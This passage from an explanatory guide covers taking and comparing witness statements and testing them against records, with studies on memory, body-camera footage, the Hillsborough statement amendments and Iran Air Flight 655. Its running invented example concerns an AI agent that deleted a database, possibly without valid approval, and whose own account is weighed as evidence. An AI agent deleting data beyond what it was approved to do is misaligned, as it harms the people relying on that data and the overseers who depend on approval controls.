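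The investigator then asks *open questions* about what the witness has said, using the witness's own words. *Specific questions* come last because they reveal the most about what the investigator suspects. Even then, a broad question should come before a narrow one. "Did anything else appear?" reveals less than "Did a warning appear?", and the answer to it may make the second question unnecessary.

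In the invented database case, suppose a colleague was on a video call with the operator that night and could see the operator's screen. In free recall, the colleague says the operator clicked on a box and that the database was gone soon afterwards.

| Question to the colleague | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| "Tell me everything you remember from joining the call until it ended." | The period under investigation |
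| "You mentioned a box. Tell me more about it." | That the box is of interest |
| "Did anything else appear on the screen?" | That something else might have appeared |
| "How long was the warning up?" | That there was a warning |

The investigator asks the first three questions and leaves out the fourth, which is close to the one that spoiled the operator's second statement. The colleague says the box contained some text, which they did not read, and remembers nothing else on the screen. The box could have been the platform's ordinary request for approval, a warning, or both. The investigator writes down "box" because "request" or "warning" would assume which it was.

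Interviewers should record every question verbatim, together with the answer. An audio recording does this best and also preserves pauses and hesitation. Interviewers can't rely on their own memory of what was said. *Who Said What?* reports that people who watched several witnesses' accounts had trouble remembering which witness had supplied which detail. Interviewers also have to think of the next question while they listen, which the study's participants did not have to do.

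A full recording would have helped with the conflicting witness summaries from Flight 587. The investigator should also note what the witness had read, watched or heard about the incident before giving the account.

### The cognitive interview

The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the *cognitive interview* in the 1980s to help cooperative witnesses remember more without leading them. A full version goes roughly like this:

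1. The interviewer explains that the witness will do most of the talking, asks them not to guess, and tells them that "I don't know" is a good answer.
2. The witness thinks back to the scene, including the place, the sounds, their mood and what they were doing. Memories come back more easily when the surroundings do.
3. The witness reports everything, even fragments and details that seem trivial, without interruption.
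4. The interviewer returns to each part of the account with open questions while the witness pictures that part. Questions about the screen come together, and questions about the phone call come together.
5. The witness goes through the events in another order, for example backwards from the end. This makes it harder to fill gaps with what usually happens.
6. The witness describes the scene as someone else there might have seen it.
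7. The interviewer goes over the account, asks for corrections, and explains how to get in touch if more comes back later.

*Memory Enhancement Techniques for Interviewing Victims and Witnesses of Crime*, a report held by the US Department of Justice, covers four experiments that compared the cognitive interview with hypnosis and the standard police interview. Many more trials followed, and Günter Köhnken and colleagues pooled 55 comparisons in *The Cognitive Interview* (1999). They found that the method increased the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and the number of incorrect ones by 0.28. Accuracy was almost the same, at 85% for the cognitive interview and 82% for the comparison interviews.

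A longer account can contain more mistakes even if it is slightly more accurate. For example, fifty details at 82% accuracy include 9 errors, and eighty details at 85% include 12. The extra details are useful if the investigator can check them against records, but less so if the witness is the only source. The change of viewpoint in step 6 is the riskiest part because it can lead witnesses to describe things they could not have seen. Leaving it out seems sensible in an incident inquiry.

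### Whether the witness should see the recording first

Police forces have argued since officers began wearing body cameras about whether an officer should be allowed to watch the footage before writing a report. Most of the largest US departments allow it, according to *Law and (rec)order* (Adams, Paterson and MacDougall, 2020).

The Major Cities Chiefs Association's position, quoted in Force Science News, is that officers should be free to view recordings before giving a statement about a critical incident. The association (2024) defends this with evidence about memory under stress. It cites a study of more than 100 officers involved in shootings, in which 94% reported distorted perceptions before or while they fired, and a small experiment in which officers used footage of a simulated use of force to correct minor, moderate and even major errors in their reports. Anderson (2025) notes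 that some officers also want to watch first because they fear that any inconsistency will make them look untruthful.

Critics reply that an officer who has seen the footage can no longer give an independent account. Researchers writing in Police1, a news site for police, add that an officer may leave out details to avoid being caught in a mistake, or play down force that the camera did not record. They ran a field experiment in which about 100 Dutch officers made a practice arrest and wrote their reports either before or after watching the footage. They advise officers to write an initial report before watching.

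The 94% figure supports the critics as much as the chiefs. Footage can correct the report of an officer who saw something that was not there. But investigators also need to know what the officer believed when they fired, and the officer may no longer be able to say after watching the footage.

Adams and colleagues tested both arguments. They had 97 students watch a theft in virtual reality while wearing a chest-mounted device that acted as a camera. A week later, some wrote a statement, watched a video and then amended the statement, while others wrote their statement only after watching the video. Half of each group saw their own footage, and the rest saw part of a nature documentary.

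| When they wrote | Own footage | Nature documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the video, with amendments after it | 43.1 details, 98.0% accurate | 32.5 details, 89.3% accurate |
| Only after the video | 48.1 details, 97.4% accurate | 32.0 details, 90.9% accurate |

The chiefs are right that watching footage makes statements more accurate. However, students who wrote a statement first and then watched the footage produced final statements that did not differ significantly in completeness or accuracy from those of students who watched first. The gain in accuracy therefore justifies showing the footage at some point, but not showing it before the first statement.

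The critics are also right, although the evidence for their view is weaker. The camera missed part of what the students saw, because their heads pointed on average 38 degrees away from their chests. Details the camera had missed made up 8% of the correct details reported by students who watched the documentary and 4% of those reported by students who watched their own footage. Part of this difference arises because watching the footage added many other correct details to the students' statements. Both groups reported roughly two details per statement that the camera had missed.

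When amending their first statements, students who had watched their footage deleted an average of 2.3 correct details, while those who had not watched it deleted almost none. The University of Sydney (2020) reports that one student removed everything about a drug deal to match the footage. The number of deletions varied greatly, so a few students probably made most of them.

These students had no job to lose and had watched a theft without taking part in it. A frightened officer may remember less, and one facing discipline has more reason to keep their account consistent with the film.

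### A statement first and a supplement afterwards

Investigators can meet most of both sides' concerns by taking a statement, showing the recording and then taking a second statement. *The Illusion of Accuracy*, by the US advocacy group Upturn, recommends such a procedure under the name "clean reporting". The ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, reports in *Should Officers Be Permitted to View Body Camera Footage* that the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department applied the same order when it installed cameras in its jails, requiring deputies to file their reports before viewing the video.

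The second statement has to be a separate document. In the Sydney experiment, the students edited their first statements, and the details they deleted were missing from the final version. If the investigator locks the first statement and puts every change into a dated supplement, those details stay in the file. The supplement should identify the recording the witness saw and mark each addition, removal or correction. It should also separate details the witness now remembers from details they saw on the recording but don't remember, because the latter add nothing to the recording.

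In the Sydney experiment, every student who wrote a first statement and then watched the footage amended it, making almost 16 changes on average. Investigators should tell witnesses in advance, and readers of the report, that such changes are normal. Otherwise the procedure will damage credibility, as officers fear. The risk is smaller where the law protects what witnesses tell investigators, as in New Zealand.

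Air accident investigators sometimes take witness accounts before they see the recorder data, because the recorders take time to recover. When an Austrian police helicopter crashed into the Achensee, a lake in the Alps, in March 2011, investigators reconstructed its path from eyewitness accounts within a few days. Bauer, whose company's method they used, reports that data from the flight recorder later confirmed the result. The last nine seconds of the data were incomplete, and the investigators filled the gaps from the accounts.

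One witness also wrongly said the helicopter had flown over from the left, when the recorder showed it coming from the right. If the witnesses had seen the flight data first, they might have avoided that error, but their agreement with the recorder would have meant little and their account of the last nine seconds would have been harder to trust.

Once the recorder data is available, investigators have to keep it from witnesses until after the first account. A pilot who has seen the radar heights may find it hard to say how high they believed they were, and that belief may explain why they did not climb.

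The database investigator also shows the colleague the platform's log only after the colleague has signed the first statement. The log lists an approval and no warning. The colleague then says in a supplement that the box was "the approval request". They may have remembered this when they saw the log, or inferred it from the log. The investigator asks which it was, the colleague isn't sure, and the supplement records both the question and the answer.

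## Comparing successive versions of a statement

The colleague's supplement in the database case lists its changes to the earlier statement. Most later statements don't, because witnesses usually retell the whole story, so the investigator has to find the changes.

### The version table

The investigator starts by splitting each version of the statement into claims to check separately. "An alarm rang for about a minute before the lights went out" contains three claims: an alarm rang, it lasted about a minute, and it came before the lights went out. The witness may be right about the alarm and wrong about the order.

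The investigator makes a table with a row for each claim and a column for each version of the statement, then assigns a code to each difference between versions.

| Code | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Added | No mention of an alarm | "An alarm rang" |
| Dropped | "An alarm rang" | No mention of an alarm |
| Contradicted | "It rang before the lights went out" | "It rang after the lights went out" |
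| Made more precise | "It rang for a while" | "It rang for about a minute" |
| Made less certain | "It rang for about a minute" | "It might have been a minute, I'm not sure" |

In a table comparing versions of a statement, an empty cell is ambiguous. A witness may leave out a claim because they no longer believe it, have forgotten it or weren't asked about it. Writing "denied", "doesn't remember" or "not asked" in the cell is clearer.

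The table also needs to show what happened between versions. The investigator lists the questions in the order the witness heard them, the documents and recordings the witness saw, and any conversations, legal advice or news reports the witness can recall. If someone else typed or edited the statement, the investigator adds that person's name.

### Tracing a new detail to its origin

When a witness adds a detail, the investigator looks for its first appearance anywhere in the file, including in the questions.

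| Possible origin | How to check |
|---|---|
| A question | Read every question up to and including the one the witness was answering |
| A record | List what the witness had seen, including anything they could open on the company's systems |
| Another witness | Find out who talked to whom, and compare dates and wording |
| The press | Compare the date of publication with the date of the statement |
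| Nowhere earlier | Rule out the other four as far as possible |

A shared mistake is the best clue that a witness took a detail from another source. If a newspaper printed the wrong time for an explosion and a witness later gives the same wrong time, the witness probably got it from the newspaper, directly or through someone else. Correct details are harder to trace, because two people who saw the same event would probably both report them.

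If an investigator finds no earlier outside source for a detail added in a later statement, the detail's origin is still unknown. The witness may have remembered it, worked it out, or heard it in a conversation that nobody wrote down.

An amendment that matches a log the witness has already seen is not independent corroboration. Suppose a witness first says that a door opened "around ten", then reads a log entry for 10:14 and says that it opened at 10:14. The witness might now remember the time, might honestly trust the log, or might dishonestly want to agree with it. The witness would probably have made the amendment whether or not it was true, so the log is still the only real evidence for the exact time. If the log's clock was wrong, the amended statement now contains the same error.

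None of this makes the amendment false, and showing a witness the log can still produce new evidence. The entry might remind the witness that a delivery driver was at the door. If the driver's records, which the witness has never seen, place him there, that agreement does support the amended account.

### Whether a changed account is an unreliable one

People cite inconsistency more often than any other reason for discrediting others, according to *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* (Fisher, Vrij and Leins, 2013). This reasoning rests on a simple idea of memory, in which details only fade. On that view, a witness who remembers more at the second interview than at the first must have got the extra details from somewhere else.

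Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell (2009), in *The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony*, raise two objections to treating inconsistency as a sign of inaccuracy. Recall depends on prompts, so a different question or setting can bring back something the witness did not recall in the first interview. A complex event also has many separate parts, so a mistake about one need not affect what the witness remembers about the others.

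To test the first objection, Gilbert showed people a video of a mock crime and had them recall it twice, with either the same prompts or different ones (*The effects of varied retrieval cues on reminiscence in eyewitness memory*, 2004). Every participant showed what psychologists call "reminiscence", recalling something in the later attempt that was missing from the earlier one, and those given different prompts showed more of it. The amount they added was not significantly correlated with their overall accuracy. The research led to a 2006 paper by Gilbert and Ronald Fisher, one of the developers of the cognitive interview.

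People who haven't studied memory greatly underestimate the accuracy of details that first appear in a later account. In 2012 the psychologist Aileen Oeberst showed participants a film of an altercation and had one group describe it immediately and again a week later. Another group estimated that 19% of the new details in the second description would be correct, but 84% were. Oeberst later made a similar comparison with law students who had watched a staged event in person.

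In *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* (2015), Krix, Sauerland and colleagues showed 84 German police students a two-minute film of a wallet theft and took one statement from each that day and another a week later. They also asked 81 Dutch detectives, who had almost 13 years' experience of interviewing witnesses on average, to estimate the results. The detectives expected details that appeared only in the second statement to be as inaccurate as direct contradictions, but these details were almost as accurate as those the students gave both times.

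Results were less favourable in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, a study of repeated cognitive interviews. About 21% of what people reported at the second interview was new. Some 88% of repeated details were correct, compared with about 70% of new ones (the paper gives both 68% and 71%). An investigator should therefore check a new detail before basing a finding on it, but discarding all new details would lose many more true ones than false ones.

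The same study found a correlation of only 0.16 between how consistent people were and how accurate they were overall, which was too weak to be statistically significant. Differences in consistency would account for less than 3% of the differences in accuracy (the square of 0.16), so a witness who gives the same account twice may well be repeating the same mistakes.

Contradictions deserve more suspicion than additions, since two incompatible claims can't both be true. They were extremely rare in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, and *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999) found that counting them helped to predict a witness's overall accuracy. But accuracy about one aspect of the event did not predict accuracy about the rest. If a witness gives two different colours for the same car, at least one is wrong and the rest of the account may need a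 closer look, but the investigator still has to check the other claims separately. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, advises interviewers to distinguish between types of inconsistency, because only some are associated with memory errors.

The detectives in the Dutch experiment told Krix and colleagues that they worried, reasonably, that new details might come from outside suggestion. The researchers had largely removed that possibility by seating the students apart and telling them not to discuss the film. But witnesses in a real inquiry talk to colleagues, read the news and answer badly worded questions. The high accuracy figures therefore apply best to new details when the investigator has looked for an outside source and found none.

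### Lies that stay consistent

These experiments involved people with no reason to lie. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, a preprint that pools 52 studies with about 4,370 participants, tested whether liars are less consistent than truth-tellers on four kinds of consistency. The effect size *g* is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

| What the researchers compared | *g* | Result |
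|---|---|---|
| Parts of one statement | 0.22 | Liars slightly less consistent, but the effect is fragile |
| One person's successive statements | 0.05 | Liars as consistent as truth-tellers |
| Statements by members of a group | 0.39 | Inconclusive |
| A statement and the evidence | 1.38 | Liars much less consistent |

The pooled results in the second row were almost ten times more probable if liars and truth-tellers did not differ than if they did. An investigator who used the version table to pick out liars would therefore do little better than guess. One likely reason is that a liar can memorise and repeat a short story, while an honest witness searches their memory each time and recalls slightly different details.

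The difference in the last row is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical liar's statement fits the evidence less well than about 92% of truth-tellers' statements.

*Strategic use of evidence* is an interviewing method based on this difference. The interviewer first asks for a free account without revealing the evidence. Suppose a security camera filmed a suspect entering a server room. The interviewer asks where the suspect went that evening, then whether they were on that floor, then whether anyone else could have used their pass. The interviewer mentions the camera only after these questions, and asks the suspect to explain any conflict. A guilty suspect who doesn't know about the camera may deny having been there, whereas an innocent one has less reason to hide an ordinary visit. If the interviewer shows the footage first, both can give a story that fits it.

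*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers disclosed it late or gradually than when they disclosed it early. It also found signs that smaller studies were affecting the results, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished, so the true effects may be smaller than the published ones.

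A bigger difficulty for incident investigators is that honest people can also contradict the evidence. Participants in these experiments generally know whether they committed the mock crime, and the researchers know that the evidence is correct. Accident witnesses may have misread a situation or forgotten it, and the instrument may be wrong, as the altimeters in the Black Hawks were. Investigators can use a conflict between a statement and a record to decide where to look next, but not as proof that anyone lied.

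The method also fails if the person has already seen the evidence, and employees can often open the logs before anyone interviews them. It was designed for suspects, and investigators who rely on voluntary cooperation could lose it if witnesses felt trapped. These investigators can still take the account before showing the records, which is good practice anyway, and tell the witness that they work in this order.

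### The Hillsborough police statements

An employer may edit a statement before investigators see it, and the changes are then better evidence about the employer than about the witness. The best-documented example followed the disaster at Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield on 15 April 1989, when supporters at a football match were crushed in fenced pens. Ninety-seven people died, and inquests found that all of them were unlawfully killed.

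South Yorkshire Police, the force in charge of the match, asked its officers to write down their recollections on plain paper, including their "fears, feelings and observations". West Midlands Police then sought these accounts as evidence for a public inquiry under Lord Justice Taylor. South Yorkshire Police had every account reviewed before handing it over.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which oversees police complaints in England and Wales, published its final report on Hillsborough in December 2025. Its announcement, *New Hillsborough report* (2025), lists 327 amended statements, over 100 more than previously uncovered and about one in four of all the force's accounts.

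IOPC's *The first amendments* explains how the force changed the accounts. The force sent 426 accounts to its solicitors, who suggested amendments to 172. Senior officers treated these suggestions as instructions. Their staff marked the changes on a copy, had it retyped, and sent the new version to the officer to sign, without necessarily saying what was different. An in-house team of police officers reviewed another 736 accounts and made similar changes.

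The force kept the originals and some of the marked-up copies. According to the IOPC's *SYP's collection of evidence*, investigators compared these with the final versions, and analysts then looked for patterns in the amendments. In 85 of the 327 accounts, the reviewers had changed only spelling, grammar or style. The changes to the other 242 went further. In one officer's account, "panic" was changed to "extreme urgency" on the solicitors' advice. The final version of another account omitted a sentence saying that no senior officer could be seen directing the police at that end of the ground.

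The force said it was removing opinion and hearsay. This aim had some justification, because formal witness statements are supposed to be factual and the officers had been told to include their feelings. Some of the removed material was opinion. Police Professional's *Hillsborough officer’s statement ‘was amended to remove police criticism’* quotes a line saying the control room had "been hit by some sort of paralysis", which a solicitor described in a fax as "comment". But a lawyer for the inquiry team wrote in June 1989 that there was no reason to exclude opinions on relevant matters.

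The IOPC tested the explanation by looking for the same kind of content in unamended accounts. If the reviewers were applying a neutral rule, they should have treated similar passages alike.

| Subject | Accounts amended | Accounts left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with radios and communication | 40 | At least 80 |
| Police planning and tactics | 31 | 13 |
| Loss of police control outside the ground | 29 | 45 |
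| Criticism of senior officers or command | 63 | 49 |
| Plans or past action to close the tunnel to the centre pens | 5 | 0 |
| Police responsibility for monitoring safety in the pens | 8 | 0 |

The first four rows show inconsistent editing, which could mean either selective removal or hurried work by several people. The last two rows are more suspicious because the reviewers missed nothing, but the numbers are small. Planning and tactics had the highest rate of amendment among the first four subjects, about 70%. At that rate, the reviewers would have caught all eight references to monitoring the pens by chance about 6% of the time.

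The timing strengthens the case, because at a meeting on 26 April 1989, before the amendments began, the force's lawyers and its deputy chief constable had argued that the police were not responsible for safety in the pens. A chief superintendent at the same meeting said that senior officers knew of a contingency to close the tunnel when the pens were full. The reviewers later cut about 200 words from an inspector's account of watching the pens and, on rare occasions, steering people away from the tunnel. He was describing what he had done, so a rule against opinion can't explain the cut.

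Some edits look harmless until an investigator compares the accounts. In several officers' accounts, a statement that police radios weren't working was changed to say that the officer's own radio wasn't working. The change is defensible because it limits each officer to what they knew first-hand, but it also makes a general failure look like a series of individual ones.

The solicitors' comments also include a clear case of fitting an account to other evidence. They asked whether an officer's reference to 1.15pm should be 2.15pm, which would agree better with what others had said. The officer may well have written the wrong hour, but if he accepted the correction, his statement would no longer independently support the others' timing. The solicitors did not always push for agreement. They noted that another officer placed the crowd differently from most of his colleagues, and advised leaving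 his account unchanged if he remembered it clearly.

Officers who signed an amended statement had not necessarily approved every change. Some told the IOPC that they had signed without noticing the amendments, and others said that senior colleagues had put pressure on them. The IOPC's *Officers' awareness of the amendment process* follows one constable's account through the dated notes on a fax. A note from 7 June 1989 recorded that he had agreed to remove some swear words but was "not inclined to alter his criticism of the briefing". Another, dated 8 June, was an instruction to retype the account as amended, with no sign that anyone had spoken to him again. When he was shown the changes years later, he said he didn't think he would have agreed to remove the paragraph on the briefing. Comparing only the first and last versions would have suggested that he had changed his mind.

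West Midlands Police received only the amended versions, apart from one original sent by mistake, and did not interview the South Yorkshire officers. The force learned in May 1989 that two sources were complaining of omissions, but did not stop the process or look into it. Despite the editing, the inquiry heard about earlier tunnel closures from some officers who gave evidence in person. The Independent reported that the local ambulance service had also altered 54 of its staff's 101 statements, according to an independent panel that examined the disaster.

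The IOPC concluded that the force had deliberately tried to deflect blame, but that no officer would have had a case to answer for misconduct over the amendments themselves. It explained that the law imposed no duty of candour towards an inquiry of this kind, so the force could present its best case as long as it did not mislead the inquiry. One senior officer would have had a case to answer over alleged pressure on colleagues who refused the changes, which he denied. A bill introduced in 2025 would create a duty of candour for public officials.

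Investigators should ask for the earliest version of every statement, along with any drafts and covering emails. An organisation that sends only signed final copies may have nothing to hide, but investigators can't complete a version table without the earlier versions.

### The operator's three statements

In the invented database case, the investigator has all three versions and the questions that produced them. Their relevant parts are as follows:

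| | First statement | Second statement | Third statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "What happened that night?" | "How long was the warning up before you clicked?" | "Is there anything you want to change?" |
| Records seen beforehand | None | None | Both logs, with their uncorrected times |
| Approval | "I approved something for the agent" | Not asked | "I approved it at 02:30:30" |
| Order of events | "The database went just after that" | Not asked | "It had already gone when I clicked" |
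| Warning | Not mentioned | Accepts that there was one | "There may have been one, I'm not sure" |
| Length of warning | Not mentioned | "A few seconds" | Not mentioned |

The investigator codes each amendment and traces it:

| Amendment | Code | First appearance |
|---|---|---|
| There was a warning | Added in the second statement | The investigator's question |
| It lasted a few seconds | Added in the second, dropped in the third | The operator's answer to a question that asked for a length of time |
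| The approval came at 02:30:30 | Made more precise in the third | The agent platform's log |
| The database had already gone | Contradicts the first statement | The uncorrected times in the two logs |
| The operator is unsure about the warning | Made less certain in the third | Unknown; the operator had seen a log with no entry for a warning |

The operator's third statement repeats an error in the uncorrected logs, which put the approval after the deletion. With the clocks matched, the approval came first, as in the operator's first statement. The operator almost certainly took the new order from the logs.

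The change could be dishonest, since clicking after the database had gone would clear the operator of approving its deletion. It could equally be an honest mistake by someone who trusted two official-looking times over a hazy memory. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, and the research on liars gives no reason to think the change itself does. The investigator keeps the first version of the order of events as the operator's own account and doesn't count the third as corroboration.

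The investigator caused the confusion over the warning by mentioning it first in a question. Asking again more carefully would not help much, because the operator now knows that the investigator has a warning in mind. The investigator therefore writes "first appears in my question" beside the mention of the warning and checks the platform, rather than asking the operator, for evidence that a warning was or was not on the screen.

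## Testing each claim against the record

After tracing the amendments, the investigator can compare the claims with the recorded data one at a time. The investigator should choose each test before reading the relevant entries.

### The steps for one claim

1. Reduce the claim to something the record could show to be wrong. "The database went just after that" becomes "the approval came before the deletion".
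2. Write down what the record should contain if the claim is true, and what it should contain if the claim is false. If the two answers are the same, this record can't test the claim.
3. Check that the instrument could have detected the event and that the entry would still exist.
4. Compare the claim with the record, allowing for the errors in both. A witness who says "about a minute" isn't wrong if the log gives 75 seconds.
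5. Class the result as supported, contradicted, not testable or unresolved.
6. If the claim and the record disagree, list the possible explanations before deciding where the mistake lies.

A claim is *supported* if the record fits it and would probably have looked different had the claim been false. It is *contradicted* if the claim and the record disagree by more than their errors allow. It is *not testable* if no surviving record could have captured the event. It is *unresolved* if a record bears on it but has gaps or errors too large to decide the matter. Separating the last two classes is useful because more data might settle an unresolved claim.

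The list in step 6 should cover the investigator as well as the witness and the instrument, because the investigator may have converted a clock time wrongly or matched the claim to the wrong entry. Sometimes the testimony and the log are both correct. For example, a guard may remember a door slamming at ten when the front door's log has no entry at ten, because the door he heard was the back door.

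In the invented database case, the investigator has already put both logs on one clock. Suppose the platform's documentation says that it logs a warning when it appears but not when it closes. Five of the claims then come out as follows:

| Claim | Expected if true | Expected if false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: "I approved something for the agent" | An approval entry | No approval entry | Supported |
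| Operator, first statement: the database went just after the approval | Approval, then deletion | Deletion, then approval | Supported |
| Operator, third statement: the database had already gone | Deletion, then approval | Approval, then deletion | Contradicted |
| Agent: it acted without approval | No approval of this deletion before the agent's command | Approval of this deletion, then the command | Unresolved |
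| Operator: the warning was up for "a few seconds" | No closing time, since the platform doesn't log it | No closing time | Not testable |

The agent's claim is unresolved because the time of its command is still unknown. The approval entry also doesn't record what the operator approved. An investigator who noted only "approval came first" could easily treat the agent's confession as disproved, when nobody has tested it yet.

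When a claim can't be tested, siding with the majority of witnesses, or with whoever had the best view, may not settle it. *Reliability of Eyewitness Reports to a Major Aviation Accident* (English and Kuzel, 2014) examined both approaches using more than 300 witness statements about a wide-body airliner that crashed in clear daylight. Over 200 of the witnesses were within an area of three square kilometres, but their answers to a yes-or-no question about a large, basic event were sometimes too divided to support a statistically significant conclusion.

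Choosing the best-placed witnesses would not have helped either. Witnesses who gave opposite reports were spread over the area in much the same way, and no viewing distance or direction stood out as better. English and Kuzel conclude that investigators are right to place little value on eyewitness accounts of aircraft crashes. Their result may not apply to slower events seen at close range, but it is a good reason not to settle an untestable claim by counting the witnesses on each side.

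### What a missing entry is worth

The warning in the database case is harder to classify. The platform is supposed to log its warnings, but the log doesn't contain one. How much an investigator can infer from the missing entry depends on the *capture rate*, the share of relevant events that a record contains.

An investigator might compare 100 nights like this one with a warning on the screen and 100 without. If the log captures 90% of warnings, it will have no entry for 10 of the nights with a warning and all 100 of the nights without one. The investigator knows only that this night has no entry, so the chance that there was a warning is 10 in 110, or about 9%.

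| Capture rate | Nights with a warning but no entry | Nights with no warning and no entry | Odds in favour of "no warning" | Chance that a warning was shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 60% | 40 | 100 | 2.5 to 1 | 29% |
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The fourth column is also the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For a missing entry, the ratio in favour of "it did not happen" is 1 / (1 − *c*), where *c* is the capture rate. The investigator updates the odds that the claim is true by multiplying them by this ratio. If the log never captures warnings, the ratio is 1 and the missing entry does not change the odds.

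The table starts from even odds, a choice the investigator has to defend. Suppose the platform is designed to warn before every deletion and does so nine times in ten. The odds then start at 9 to 1 in favour of a warning. At a capture rate of 90%, the missing entry lowers them to 9 to 10, or a 47% chance that there was a warning. At a capture rate of 60%, the chance is still 78%. Investigators who agree about the log can still disagree about whether there was a warning if they started from different odds, so each should state their starting odds.

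This calculation assumes that the log never lists a warning that was not shown. A few such false entries would make little difference to the value of a gap. If 5% of nights without a warning produced an entry anyway, the ratio at 90% would fall only from 10 to 9.5. False entries would matter much more if the log did contain an entry, because at that 5% rate the entry would favour a warning by 18 to 1 (90% to 5%) instead of proving that there was one.

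The calculation also assumes that losses are unrelated to the event. This is the riskier assumption, because systems often lose entries when something is going wrong, and someone may have removed the entry because of what it showed. If the platform captures 90% of warnings on an ordinary day but only 50% while a server is deleting a large database, the 50% figure applies, and the ratio is 2 instead of 10. The platform logged the approval, so it was not completely down, but a different part of the software may write the entries for warnings. The investigator therefore needs a capture rate measured under similar conditions rather than a supplier's general assurance.

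Likelihood ratios also apply to people's answers. The operator agreed that there had been a warning when asked a question that assumed one. Suppose that 80% of operators would agree if there had been a warning, and 60% would agree if there had not. The answer would favour a warning by only 80 to 60, or about 1.3 to 1. These percentages are invented, but the advice to give little weight to a contaminated amendment rests on a similarly low ratio.

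Investigators can multiply the ratios from several pieces of evidence, but only if the pieces are independent given each possible answer. Testimony from a colleague who had heard the operator talk about a warning would add very little to the operator's own account.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The crew later reported that the aircraft had been descending towards them at high speed while transmitting a military identification code.

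The ship's combat system recorded the radar data second by second and the buttons operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compared the crew's statements with these recordings. The codes in the table come from the aircraft's *transponder*, a device that replies to radio queries. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III.

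| Claim by the crew | The ship's tapes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft was at 7,800 feet and descending | Above 12,000 feet and climbing when the captain turned the firing key | Contradicted |
| It was flying at 445 knots | About 380 knots | Contradicted |
| It was transmitting Mode II code 1100 | Only Mode III code 6760 | Contradicted |
| An operator saw code 1100 on his display | Only codes that the system had matched to an aircraft | Not testable from the tapes |

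The difference in altitude is far too large to be measurement error. Just before the first missile hit, the airliner's transponder reported an altitude of 12,900 feet, and two seconds later the ship's radar measured 13,500. The figure given by the ship's crew was more than 4,000 feet below the recorded altitude. The pilot had also told Iranian air traffic control that he was leaving 12,000 feet, and that report did not depend on the US Navy's equipment.

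The crew had even broadcast the correct altitudes in the ship's radio warnings to the aircraft. In the recordings, they give 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

Another US ship, the frigate Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the frigate's radar showed a gradual climb, and its captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft to be civilian. He kept this to himself because he assumed Vincennes had better information. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* describes how his specialists recognised the commercial transponder code at almost the moment Vincennes fired its missiles. The two ships were exchanging track data by radio, so an investigator should count Sides as a separate source only for what its own equipment measured.

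The inquiry's explanation of the military code is convincing. An operator selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. His display picked up codes from a set distance, which did not adjust automatically as the aircraft moved. He left it set near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the display could have picked up a code from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator may well have seen code 1100, as he said, and attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

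At least four operators remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Thirty-one seconds after the first missile hit, the tapes show the airliner at 8,300 feet, and ten seconds later at 6,500 feet. The inquiry concluded that one of these operators had remembered the airliner's altitude as it fell. The others may have done the same.

But crew members also recalled hearing reports of a descent before the captain fired, and a reading from after the hit can't explain those reports. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who called out updates as the aircraft approached. The inquiry suggested that he had given only the distance and others took it for altitude, or that he had mixed up the two numbers on his screen. An endorsement of the report describes the supposed descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which fits this suggestion because a listener who took distances of 12, 11 and 10 miles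 for thousands of feet would hear that rate. The coordinator's own memory of 10,000 feet at 10 miles also fits.

The inquiry also drew on a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearing had closed. They suggested *scenario fulfilment*, meaning that the coordinator was convinced he was watching an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. This is plausible, since he was under great stress, but it is hard to test because it would explain almost any mistake that made the aircraft look hostile.

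The Naval History and Heritage Command gives a different explanation. The ship had first tracked the airliner as number 4474 and then switched to 4131, the number that Sides was using. The system reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When the captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

The tapes partly support this. They show that an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds during the minute after 06:52, when the aircraft with that number was about 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew attributed to the airliner. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up of track numbers, but its reasoning covers only the possibility that two aircraft shared 4131, so someone could still have asked about the old number.

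Track number 4474 left the system about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, by about 06:53:45 at the latest. The inquiry found that the altitudes passed to the captain were correct until about then. The old track number could therefore explain the wrong speed, and perhaps an early report of a descent, but not the reports that continued as the aircraft came closer.

The record therefore contradicts the crew's claim about altitude, but the reason for their mistake is unresolved. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted this when he endorsed the report. He wrote that three other crew members had supported the coordinator's belief but might not have reached it independently. One man who reported a drop in altitude had heard about it, and his console did not display altitude.

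Crowe had reason to be careful. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had first told the public the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 mph and outside its air corridor. Fogarty's inquiry contradicted all three claims.

### The Post Office and Horizon

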